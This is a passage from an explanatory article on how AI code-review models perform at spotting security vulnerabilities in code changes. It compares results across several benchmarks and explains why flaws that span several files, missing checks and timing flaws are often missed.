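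There is even less evidence on false alarms. PRGuard blocked 5 of the 50 benign controls with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek, close to the 10% rate in the example above. Ordinary changes may trigger fewer false alarms, since the controls all come from security-sensitive code. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six controls it received, but a reviewer that wrongly blocks 30% of safe changes would still pass all six about 12% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a reviewer's false positive rate is below 1%, a team would need to see it clear about 300 safe changes without a mistake, though safe changes are far easier to collect than vulnerable ones.

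### Language models as graders

Scoring a diagnosis means deciding whether a comment in ordinary prose describes the target vulnerability. A team can do this by hand for a dozen cases, but researchers with thousands of reviews usually use a language model, whose mistakes affect the score.

The verdict doesn't need such a grader if the reviewer states it in a fixed form. Cichoń and Dmitruk required each answer to begin with a line stating the verdict, which a simple program could read. They then had three language models read the full answers and classify the conclusion of each. The median change in paired accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points, but the change was large for some models. GPT-5.2's paired accuracy fell from 11.1% to 6.4% with one grader. A modified version of the open model gpt-oss-20b labelled both functions vulnerable in 99% of pairs, but its explanations often contradicted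 the label, and its paired accuracy rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18% with the graders. The stated verdict is the one to score if a team's merge rule depends on it.

Grading a diagnosis requires criteria, which Chen and colleagues fixed in advance. Two language models graded each review separately without knowing which product had written it. Two people then settled every disagreement between the models together and checked some of the agreements. Because they decided jointly, there is no measure of how often the two people would have disagreed. If the researchers revised the criteria for a case, they regraded every review that depended on them.

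Yang and colleagues had a single grader, Claude Opus 5.5, write its own criteria. It starts from a reference description of the flaw and lists three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones, such as what triggers it and which check is missing. It then looks for a finding that meets them and confirms that the flaw is present in the code. Writing the criteria first should make the grader less likely to credit a finding because it sounds right. However, the grader can see the reviewer's findings while it writes the criteria, and it writes a new list for each report, so two reviewers may be graded on slightly different criteria for the same flaw.

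Two flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show how close these judgements can be. In one, clearing a setting left its old value in use. A reviewer spotted the missing reset but called the problem a dangling pointer, which is a different kind of error, and cited the wrong place. Claude Opus 5.5 gave credit, but an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not. In the other, a reviewer noticed that a request pointed into memory owned by a connection, but called this a leak and a possible future hazard, when the program was already using that memory after releasing it. Sonnet gave credit and Opus did not. The researchers sided with Opus both times because only the first reviewer had understood what went wrong.

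The two graders, Opus and Sonnet, agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Yang and colleagues then checked 50 of the grades by hand, with some help from a language model. They endorsed all 25 of the agreements they sampled at random. Of the 25 disagreements they selected, they sided with Opus on 21 and with Sonnet on 4. This is reassuring, though 25 correct agreements in a row could still happen fairly easily if the graders were jointly wrong 5% of the time. When Opus erred, it was too generous, sometimes filling in a missing step of the argument or combining several partial findings into a complete one.

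Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own reviews. Switching the grader from Sonnet to Opus reversed seven of Opus's own results, four in its favour and three against, a net gain of one case in 265. GPT-6 sol gained eight from the same switch. There is no sign here that Opus grades its own reviews more generously than Sonnet does, but both graders are Anthropic models, so a shared preference for Anthropic's reviewers would not show up in the comparison. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, drafted most of the reference descriptions and was also among the models tested. The team has released the reports and grades, so anyone can run a better check with a grader from a different company.

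Reviews of fixed versions need a different grading question. Yang and colleagues' grader credits a finding only if it describes the target vulnerability and that vulnerability is present in the code. Fixed versions don't contain the vulnerability, so the grader never credited a finding on one, which could be mistaken for a false positive rate of zero. A reviewer that wrongly insists the flaw is still there gets the same "no" as one that reports nothing. Treating every comment on the relevant file as a false alarm would be far too harsh, since about three quarters of the reviews of fixed versions contained such a comment. The researchers therefore give no false positive rate or paired accuracy. To get paired accuracy for diagnoses, a tester should first confirm that the repair works, for example by rerunning the proof of concept, and then ask the grader only whether the review claims that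 the original flaw is present.

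## What current AI reviewers find and miss

Yang and colleagues' SecPRBench contains 265 code changes that introduced flaws. They come from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust: the Firefox browser, the JavaScript engine V8, the encryption library OpenSSL, the databases SQLite and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg, the font library FreeType, curl, and Wasmtime, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format.

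Each of the eight models reviewed every change once, and could search files and run shell commands for up to an hour. Five ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding harness, and the three GPT models ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart. Recall here counts correct diagnoses, not verdicts.

### Eight models on the same changes

| Model | Recall | First finding correct | Findings per change | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
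|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 3.1 | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 3.1 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 3.6 | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 2.6 | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 2.2 | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 1.6 | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 2.2 | $3.33 | 11.5 |

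The figures for the first finding are ranges because it was not always clear which finding the grader had credited. The costs are the researchers' estimates.

The top four models are statistically tied. Each model reviewed each change only once, so a second run could easily reorder them, and Claude Opus 5.5 was also the grader. Price and speed are better grounds for choosing among the four because they differ widely. GLM 5.3 cost about 11 times as much per change as Opus 5.5 and took about 15 times as long. Among the lower-ranked models, GPT-6 luna matched GPT-5.6 sol's recall at two cents per change instead of 74.

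The gap between the top four models and the rest is wider on hard flaws than in the recall column. Yang and colleagues grouped the flaws by how many of the other seven models had found them. On easy flaws, which six or seven others had found, every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90%. On contested flaws, which only one to three others had found, the top four found 48% to 57%, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna found 10% to 19%. A team that tests two reviewers on a dozen obvious flaws may therefore see no difference between them, even if one finds several times as many of the hard ones.

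Running several models on each change helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 of the 265 flaws (89.8%). They missed about 10%, compared with the roughly 1% expected if their misses were independent. Using all three would cost nearly $9 a change and produce about ten findings to read, many of them presumably duplicates. Adding Opus 5.5 caught three more flaws, and the remaining four models caught one more between them.

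None of the eight models found the remaining 23 flaws. If each model's misses were independent of the others', the expected number would be less than one. For nearly all 23, at least four models reported problems in the code change, but none identified the actual flaw. The flaws may be hard to find, or the models may share a gap in their training data. The grading criteria may also have been too strict, or the grader may have made the same mistake repeatedly. Yang and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

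The table also doesn't show how many findings were wrong, but the fixed versions hint at how much these reviewers report. After the repair, GLM 5.3 still reported something on 97% of changes, Opus 5.5 on 85% and GPT-5.6 sol on 60%. The models did respond to repairs. When a model's only finding had correctly diagnosed the flaw, its review of the fixed version contained no findings 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding had been wrong.

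Yang and colleagues encouraged long reviews by instructing the Claude Code models to report each plausible failure, state their uncertainty and keep looking after each finding. A commercial reviewer that uses the same model but suppresses doubtful comments could have lower recall.

### Logic errors and flaws that span several files

Recall also depended on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
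|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 40.0% | 73.1% | 85.6% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 45.5% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Logic error | 86 | 18.6% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |

A memory-safety flaw makes a program read or write memory it should not touch. In an integer overflow, a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Concurrency flaws arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Ten cases are too few to say much about them. In a logic error, each operation may be legal by itself, but the program as a whole does the wrong thing. Logic errors account for 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found.

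Part of the gap between memory safety and logic errors comes from V8, which supplied about a third of the logic errors and had the lowest average recall of the nine projects, at 45.2%. Outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors than on memory safety, by 4 to 22 points, although several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

For most web teams, the row for logic errors is the most relevant. Languages such as Python and JavaScript manage memory for the programmer, so the memory flaws that these reviewers found most reliably are rare in web code. Even the logic-error row is only a rough guide, because the invoice page's missing ownership check is a very different logic error from a mistake in a JavaScript engine.

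Flaws that involved more files were also harder to find. For each flaw, Yang and colleagues marked the files a reader needs to understand how it works. Average recall was 69.6% when there was one such file and 38.5% when there were five or more. Larger diffs don't explain the whole drop, because recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched at least six files. Outside V8 the fall was smaller, from 70.3% to 51.6%, and only eight of those flaws involved five or more files. A flaw's age had no clear connection with whether the models found it.

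*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. The researchers gave agents the public description of a flaw and asked them to locate, to within five lines, both where outside input enters the program and where it does damage. The small Qwen3.5 models did worse as the number of steps between these two places grew. On the 31 flaws with the most steps, the best of nine combinations of stronger models and harnesses located only seven. These results aren't comparable with recall on SecPRBench, because a reviewer could explain a flaw well without locating it to within five lines. But the task was easier than reviewing a new pull request in one respect, since the agents were told which flaw to look for.

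### The right file with the wrong explanation

The eight models produced 779 misses. In 68% of these, the model reported something in a file that held part of the flaw, but described a different problem. In 22% it opened such a file and reported nothing at all, and in 9% its only findings were in other files. The model almost never failed to open the right file, but this was easy because the diff nearly always includes it.

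If Yang and colleagues had counted any finding in the right file as correct, average recall would have risen from 63% to about 88%. A tester who checks only whether the reviewer commented in the right place would get a similarly inflated figure, and would be making the same error as one who counts CodeRabbit's misdirected blocks as successes.

One case is a nine-line change to curl's code for SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. The change left a request with a pointer into the connection's memory, so once curl released the connection, the pointer led to freed memory. According to curl's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026), a second SMB request to the same host then made curl read that memory and possibly copy it into an outgoing message. The project considered the flaw extremely hard to exploit, but it shipped in every version from 8.13.0 to 8.18.0.

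All eight models reported something in the file. Four reported that curl leaked the memory, meaning that curl never released it, and the three GPT models labeled the line a logic bug. A developer who believed the leak reports would look for a place to release the memory sooner and could easily leave the flaw in place.

The Wasmtime flaw from earlier, a mix-up between two kinds of table index, shows how precise a diagnosis may need to be. OSV's *CVE-2026-34946* (2026) attributes it to a refactoring, a reorganisation of code that should not change its behaviour, in which the developers forgot to update Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers. Under Yang and colleagues' criteria, a general warning that the index might be out of bounds gets no credit, even if it is attached to the right call. That seems fair, because if a developer responded by adding a bounds check, the code would still use the wrong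 table whenever the mistaken index happened to be valid.

A wrong explanation in the right place may still be useful. Most of these findings described a different flaw from the real one, and few described the code as safe. About half named a function involved in the real flaw. A maintainer who knows the code might find the real flaw while investigating the false one. But a busy maintainer may just check the claim, see that it is wrong and dismiss the comment. SecPRBench doesn't include human readers, so it can't show which outcome is more common.

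The models also missed vulnerabilities in different ways. In 93% of its misses, GLM 5.3 reported a different problem in the right file. GPT-5.6 sol did so in 54% of its misses and reported nothing in another 35%, and in those cases a human reviewer has no reason to look again. These percentages all depend on the grader's rejections, most of which nobody checked by hand.

### A newer model and two security harnesses

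GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol ran in the same harness with the same reasoning effort, so the difference between their results mostly shows the effect of the newer model. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Its recall was 34 points higher on integer overflows and 24 points higher on logic errors, and it cost slightly less per change. Scores for AI reviewers evidently go out of date fast, so a team that tested one a year ago should test again before deciding what AI reviewers can't do.

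GPT-6 sol also reported more findings per change than GPT-5.6 sol (3.1 against 1.7) and returned fewer empty reviews (14 against 41), so some of its gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting. The first finding was correct on 44% to 46% of changes for GPT-5.6 sol and 45% to 57% for GPT-6 sol. A developer who reads only the first comment would see little improvement if the newer model performed near the bottom of its range.

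Yang and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed the harness, using two that their vendors had built for security work:

| Harness and model | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 sol | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 | 7.3 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 | 1.1 |
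| Defending Code, Opus 5.5 | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 | 7.6 |

The two Opus rows cover the 260 changes that Anthropic's Defending Code harness completed. Costs and times are medians in the Opus rows and averages in the GPT rows.

OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points. It missed 31 flaws that the same model had found in the ordinary harness, reporting nothing for 21 of them, and found nine that the model had missed there. Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, finding 31 flaws that the model had missed in the ordinary harness and missing 11 that it had found. It found all ten concurrency flaws, while no model in an ordinary harness had found more than six. It also found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed, so a current model can find at least those six.

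Defending Code produced about 77 additional findings for each additional target vulnerability it found, and its reports on the six hardest flaws contained between 14 and 32 findings each. Its first finding was correct at most 54.6% of the time, the same upper limit as Opus 5.5 in the ordinary harness. A security team that sorts through findings full time might accept this, but most developers waiting to merge a pull request won't. Codex Security found fewer flaws but also gave the reader less to check, with about six fewer findings for each flaw lost.

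SecPRBench's scoring puts cautious harnesses at a disadvantage. Recall counts only changes that contain a flaw, so a harness never gets credit for reporting nothing, even though most changes in daily use are safe and reporting nothing is usually correct. Yang and colleagues also ran Codex Security as a static scan of the diff, without its ability to delegate work to several agents, and barred it from long builds and tests. The full product tries to confirm a flaw before reporting it, so their result is weak evidence of how well it performs. Prompts and budgets also differed between harnesses, so the differences in recall can't be attributed to any one feature.

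In this test, moving from GPT-5.6 sol to GPT-6 sol gained far more than adding a security harness did, and it cost nothing extra.

### Web applications

SecPRBench contains no web applications. The 2026 test that comes closest to covering them is from Airbnb. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws into the company's own code. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's engineers had later confirmed each flaw. The AI reviewers got the diff, access to the repository and the same instructions that Airbnb uses on its real pull requests.

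GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws (52.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13 (32.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 found seven (17.5%). Each model was run only once on this small set, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 is 37.5% to 67.1%. Only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also graded the reviews, and the researchers did not measure whether it favoured its own.

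The test can't show that web flaws are harder to find than flaws in systems code, because all three models are older than the leaders on SecPRBench and had weaker tools. They could search for files by name but not by content, which makes it laborious to find every place that calls a function.

The misses followed the opposite pattern from those in SecPRBench. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 reported nothing on 74% of the flaws they missed, and Opus 4.7 on 90%. Airbnb's instructions probably account for much of this. The company told the models to leave out findings with a confidence below 0.7 and to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm, while Yang and colleagues had asked for anything plausible. A reviewer's instructions seem to strongly affect whether it misses a flaw silently or gives a wrong diagnosis.

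Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also had the same models audit existing code. Sonnet 4.6 found 71.4% of 49 flaws, GPT-5.5 found 61.2% and Opus 4.7 found 36.7%. This time the models had a list of files to start from, looser rules about what to report and worked examples of common flaws, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the pull-request test. But they suggest that a model may be capable of more than a poor score on pull requests indicates. In the pull-request test, Opus 4.7 dismissed 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files.

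All three models consistently missed some types of flaw. They missed known vulnerabilities in outside libraries, which a reviewer can't identify without a database of affected versions. A company can check for these with an ordinary dependency scanner. The models also missed the exposure of fields that the company treats as internal, because nothing in the code marked them as sensitive. Someone needs to document which fields are sensitive. The models also missed flaws in business rules, requests that could exhaust the system's resources, and dangerous input that passed through several services before doing harm.

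*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific test for missing ownership checks, using 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. An agent that searched each repository without a set procedure found three of them. The same model found 19 when a harness first listed the application's routes (the addresses at which it accepts requests) and then made the model work out what access rule each route should enforce and what request would break it. The count falls to 17 if a finding must also disappear when the code is fixed. The rule-based scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none.

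These audits covered whole applications with a median of 220 routes. In a pull request, the diff shows which routes to examine, so the unguided agent's three out of 30 probably understates what it would find there. However, the false alarms may persist in pull requests. A language model that checked the route-by-route findings confirmed only 51% of them.

Most of these benchmarks use public flaws, which models may recognize from their training data. The comparison of flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff was inconclusive, but *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly. In that study, agents attacked running applications with and without the software's name and other identifying details disguised. On 20 selected flaws, they succeeded in 21.25% of attempts with the disguise and 40.83% without it. The agents were breaking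 into applications rather than reviewing changes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code review. Still, the reviewers on SecPRBench could see that they were reading Firefox or curl, and some of their recall may come from training data about those projects' flaws. Airbnb's test is much less exposed to this problem because its flaws came from internal tickets about the company's own code.

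## Why flaws that span several parts of a program are missed

In a real application, the invoice page would probably be spread over several files. Suppose the developer's pull request adds only the first function below, and the other two are already in the shop's code:

```
# routes/invoices.py (new)
@login_required
def download_invoice(number):
    return pdf(load_invoice(number, current_user))

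# services/invoices.py (unchanged)
def load_invoice(number, user):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    invoice.language = user.language
    return invoice

# db/invoices.py (unchanged)
def find_invoice(number):
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", number)
```

The new function handles the route for invoice downloads. It checks that the user is logged in, then passes the invoice number and the customer to a helper, which fetches the invoice and sets the language to print it in. The helper doesn't check who owns the invoice, because until now only accounts staff used it, and they may read every invoice. The new route opens the helper to customers, so any logged-in customer can download other people's invoices by trying numbers.

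It is hard to say which function is at fault because the developer could put the missing check in any of the three. A check in the helper or the query, however, would have to exempt staff.

### Three reviewers and three files

A function classifier judges each function separately. The query passes the number as data, so it shows no sign of injection. The helper does nothing dangerous, and the route has a login check, so the classifier will probably mark all three as safe. Better training data wouldn't solve this, because `load_invoice` is safe when staff call it and unsafe when customers do, and a single label can't be correct for both.

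A model that reads only the diff sees the route but not the helper, `load_invoice`. It has to guess whether the helper uses `current_user` to check ownership, and either guess will be wrong for some routes. At best, it can leave a comment requesting confirmation from the developer that `load_invoice` checks the owner, which is useful if somebody follows it up.

An agent can open the other two files and still miss the flaw in several ways. It may classify the change as routine and open nothing, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on 12 of Airbnb's 40 pull requests. It may open the helper, find that it takes a user, and stop there. It may read all three files and report, correctly, that nothing limits how many invoice numbers a customer can try, but adding a limit would only slow the theft. Or it may follow the whole path correctly but lack the information that customers are supposed to see only their own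 invoices.

These failures need different remedies, so it matters which ones cause the misses. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment on code outside the diff, unstated rules and surface cues. For missing checks, timing and code that an agent opens but doesn't use, the evidence is mostly patterns in what reviewers missed, and those patterns could have other explanations.

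### Decisive code outside the diff

The clearest test is *VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It started with 307 commits that other datasets or automatic tools had identified as the source of vulnerabilities, and kept the 111 that passed a manual audit. The audit most often rejected a commit because it was only the last to edit the faulty line. For each remaining case, an annotator marked the code that a reader needs to establish the flaw: the lines that introduce it, the place where it does harm, the path an attacker's input takes, and any definitions elsewhere that the change depends on. The marked code came to about four blocks per case, in about two files.

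The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 either the diff alone or the diff with the marked code. It named the flaw 27.0% of the time with the diff alone and 75.1% of the time with the marked code added. The model and the changes were the same, so the added code must account for the gain.

An agent that can open files would probably gain less than the full 48 points. The marked code contained only the relevant parts, which an agent would have to find among thousands of other files. The annotator also worked from suggestions by two agents that knew the answer, one of them running GPT-5.5 itself.

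Showing a model only part of a program can also produce false alarms. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested six models on short excerpts from programs. One flaw they tested for was failing to release a resource, such as an open file, after use. The models flagged 75% of the functions with this flaw but also 73% of the safe ones, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. A function can safely leave the release to other code, and Hu and colleagues think the models assumed the flaw was present whenever the excerpt didn't show the release. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun the test with the rest of the code included.

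### Code the agent opened but didn't cite

Li and colleagues also ran seven models as agents on the same 111 commits, all in the same harness. Each agent could explore the repository and then had to submit a verdict, an explanation and a list of the code that supported it. The researchers recorded how much of the marked code each agent opened and how much it cited:

| Model | Marked code opened | Marked code cited | Changes called vulnerable |
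|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% |

All the agents opened most of the relevant code, but those that opened the most didn't cite the most. Agents cited the lines that introduced the flaw more often than the definitions those lines depended on (62% against 24% on average). In the invoice example, that would mean citing the new route but not the helper it relies on.

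The agents may have used code that they didn't cite, so the table doesn't quite show that they read the decisive code and failed to use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited little but still called about as many changes vulnerable as GPT-5.5 did. The scoring also counts the lines of whole functions, so an agent that cites only the three lines that matter in a long function gets little credit. The gap between reading and citing is much smaller for GPT-5.5 when measured in files instead of lines: it opened 87% of the relevant files and cited 80%. Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 90% and cited 49%, a gap that is harder to explain by brief citation.

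Every change in the set is vulnerable, so the last column can't show false alarms. Li and colleagues didn't score whether the explanations were right, so these results don't show whether agents that left out a block also got the flaw wrong.

There is better evidence that a model can misread code it has been given. GPT-5.5 failed to name the flaw in a quarter of samples even when it had all the marked code. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, described a safe login page in which one function prepared a database query and its values separately and another passed both to the database library. None of the models they tested followed the values from one function to the other, and GPT-4 called the page vulnerable to injection.

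In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the code surrounding the function under review, including up to three levels of functions that called it. The models, the newest of which were Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still often named the wrong cause. The researchers sorted the mistakes into 12 types. Misreading the code and faulty logic were far more common than inventing code. One frequent mistake was ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check that was already there.

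A team whose AI reviewer logs the files it opens can check whether the reviewer had opened the file that reveals a missed flaw. If it hadn't, better search might help. If it had, giving it access to more code probably won't.

### A check that isn't there

A reviewer could show that the original invoice page had an injection flaw by finding one path from the customer's text to the database. But to show that nothing checks ownership, a reviewer has to look everywhere the check could be: the route, the helper, the query, any filter that runs before all routes, and, in some databases, the access rules attached to the table. An agent that stops early may well have searched enough to find the injection, but it can't yet know that the ownership check is missing.

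Results on real flaws fit this account. CodeRabbit identified the missing protection in only 3 of the 14 cases from Chen and colleagues in which a protection was absent. Duarte and colleagues' agent found far more access-control flaws when a harness took it through the routes one at a time. But the harness changed several things at once, so the gain could have come from listing the routes, stating the rules, or doing more work on each route.

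A proper test of whether AI reviewers treat a deleted check differently from one that was never written would present the same flaw both ways. Chen and colleagues have 37 cases in which the change removes a protection and seven in which a security fix leaves one out. These cases come from different flaws, so a difference in scores between the two groups could have other causes.

In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues planted mistakes in step-by-step written accounts of how a program uses memory, rather than in code, and asked language models to find them. GPT-4.1, an older model, caught 86% to 100% of planted contradictions between an account's findings and its verdict, depending on the type of flaw. It caught only 10% to 44% of gaps in an account's coverage of the program's steps, such as a missing step. A model from Mistral caught nearly all of both. Gaps seem harder for some models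 to notice, but not all language models have this weakness.

### Rules and limits that nobody wrote down

The three files don't show whether an invoice is meant to be private to one customer. The shop might want an accountant to see all her clients' invoices, or a company's employees to see each other's. The code would look the same in either case, and the ownership check a reviewer asks for could be wrong.

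Missing limits are hard to catch for the same reason. A page that lists all of a customer's invoices at once would work for someone with a dozen, but a wholesaler with 200,000 could tie up the server just by opening it. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security firm Theori, argues in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that to judge whether code can exhaust a system's resources, a model has to know how many requests the service should handle and how large an upload can be. That information often isn't in the code.

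Theori's figures come from Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published in July 2026. Theori sells Xint, an automated security-testing platform, so it benefits if people worry about these flaws. Its researchers had models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications. They added one large application, a message board that AI had rewritten from an older system, scanned all 28 with Xint, and counted 434 flaws that passed their checks:

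| Type of flaw | Small applications (196 flaws) | Large application (238 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |

According to Xint, the small applications usually had correct simple ownership checks, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. Finer permissions failed in larger code, where someone who managed one board could also edit a board they didn't manage. Theori hypothesizes that this happens because an ownership check is local and easy to write, while a rule that covers hundreds of addresses will be missing at a few of them.

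That seems right, but the comparison rests on one large application, which was a rewrite rather than a new build. The percentages are shares of the flaws found, so they don't measure how often the code got an access rule wrong, and an application with more permissions has more chances to get one wrong. The report's claim that injection, which a reader can see in one line, "barely showed up" may also be too strong. Its chart has 44 injection flaws of various kinds, about 10% of the total, and the report acknowledges that the large application had trouble with injection as well as access control.

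These are also flaws that AI introduced when writing code, rather than flaws that AI reviewers missed. The same models now write and review code, so a model may well miss the same rule in both tasks, but Theori didn't test that. Its automated scanner found all 434 flaws, so automated review can detect at least some flaws of this kind.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, tested the effect of stating the rule explicitly. For pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul, one model wrote down the condition that only the repaired function met, and another model then judged each function against it. Adding the written rule raised the F1 score by 0.09 to 0.35, depending on the models, and the best combination judged 64.4% of the pairs correctly. But the model that wrote the rule had seen the repair and the public description of the flaw. A reviewer has neither, and a rule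 written from the repair can give away the answer. The result therefore shows that fairly small models can often check a rule they are given, but it provides little evidence about whether they could work out the rule themselves.

Wang and Huang also argue that the same code can be secure or vulnerable depending on what a project expects of it. The shop's `load_invoice` illustrates this better than one of their own examples, because it is safe for one caller and unsafe for another. Their example lists identical code from the mruby project once as the fixed version and once as the vulnerable version, but the two entries concern different flaws. The repair for one flaw left the other in place, so the code was vulnerable in both entries.

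The obvious step for a team is to write its rules in the reviewer's instruction file. A team can write a rule such as "Customers may read only their own invoices" in one line and, unlike Wang and Huang's rules, without knowing about a particular flaw. None of these studies measured how much this would help.

### Timing and shared state

Suppose the shop lets customers pay an invoice with a gift voucher. The code reads the voucher's balance, checks that it covers the invoice, and subtracts the amount. Every line is correct when requests run one after the other. But if a customer sends two requests at the same moment, both can read the old balance before either subtracts anything, and the customer spends the same money twice.

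The steps of two requests can interleave in 20 different orders if each request has three steps, and in 184,756 if each has ten. A reviewer can usually find the flaw without checking every order, by noticing that the code reads a shared record, makes a decision and then writes to the record without locking it. But the reviewer still has to realise that requests can overlap, and find any other code that changes that record.

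Timing is a plausible reason for misses, but there isn't much data on it. Theori counted 30 timing-related flaws among its 434. SecPRBench has only ten, and Anthropic's Defending Code harness found all of them, which ordinary harnesses had not. This suggests that a longer search can be enough. Isolating timing as a cause would require testing the same faulty logic with and without the overlap in timing, which none of these studies did.

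### Judging code by how it looks

The new invoice route has a login check above it and passes the current user to the helper. Both look like access control, and a reviewer that relies on such cues will approve the route.

Ullah and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models relied on cues of this sort. They tested eight models on 228 short pieces of code and compared the models' explanations with ones written by security experts. The verdict and explanation usually agreed, but some correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, and every model sometimes described the code correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. Changing only the names of functions or variables, or adding library functions, could lead to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM2. These edits didn't alter whether the code was vulnerable, so the changed answers must have come from how the code looked.

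Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. Lu and colleagues found that 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) were based on the wrong cause. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the line that contained it as "good practice". A developer who followed that advice would have changed the wrong line. GPT-5 did the grading and agreed with human graders about 95% of the time. With a plain prompt, all ten models' reasoning scores fell when the researchers rewrote 100 small textbook programs without changing their behaviour.

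Hu and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Each vulnerable function had a use-after-free flaw, meaning the program keeps using memory after releasing it. All three models got about 60% of the verdicts right, compared with 50% for guessing. They named the correct type of flaw for only 13% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, and they flagged both versions as vulnerable in 33% to 44% of the pairs. The models saw only an excerpt of the code, so an agent with access to the repository might do considerably better.

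In a larger test with six models and 1,468 functions, every model flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 real flaws escaped all six. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to code that resembles a vulnerability and then produce reasons for the verdict. They also found that the models' reasoning contained mistakes about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. For example, 39% of the explanations in both groups got the order of memory operations wrong.

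Researchers have concluded that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the written explanation may instead have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, or the automatic checks may be catching errors that don't matter. In all three cases, a detailed explanation is poor evidence that the verdict is correct.

Agents that can read the whole repository make a similar mistake. In most of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent described a different problem in the right file. Their test can't show whether surface cues caused this.

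### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes explain missed flaws with a result from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to nearly every question about what programs do, such as whether a program can send an invoice to the wrong customer.

The argument is short. Suppose somebody had a detector that always finished and always answered that question correctly. Take any program P that has nothing to do with invoices, and build a new program around it:

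```
run P
send an invoice to the wrong customer
```

The new program sends the invoice only if P stops. The detector's answer would therefore reveal whether P stops, for any P. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the detector can't exist.

The theorem rules out a detector that is always right on every program. It allows one that never misses a flaw but raises some false alarms, one that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that is always right about some limited class of programs. The same limit applies to rule-based scanners.

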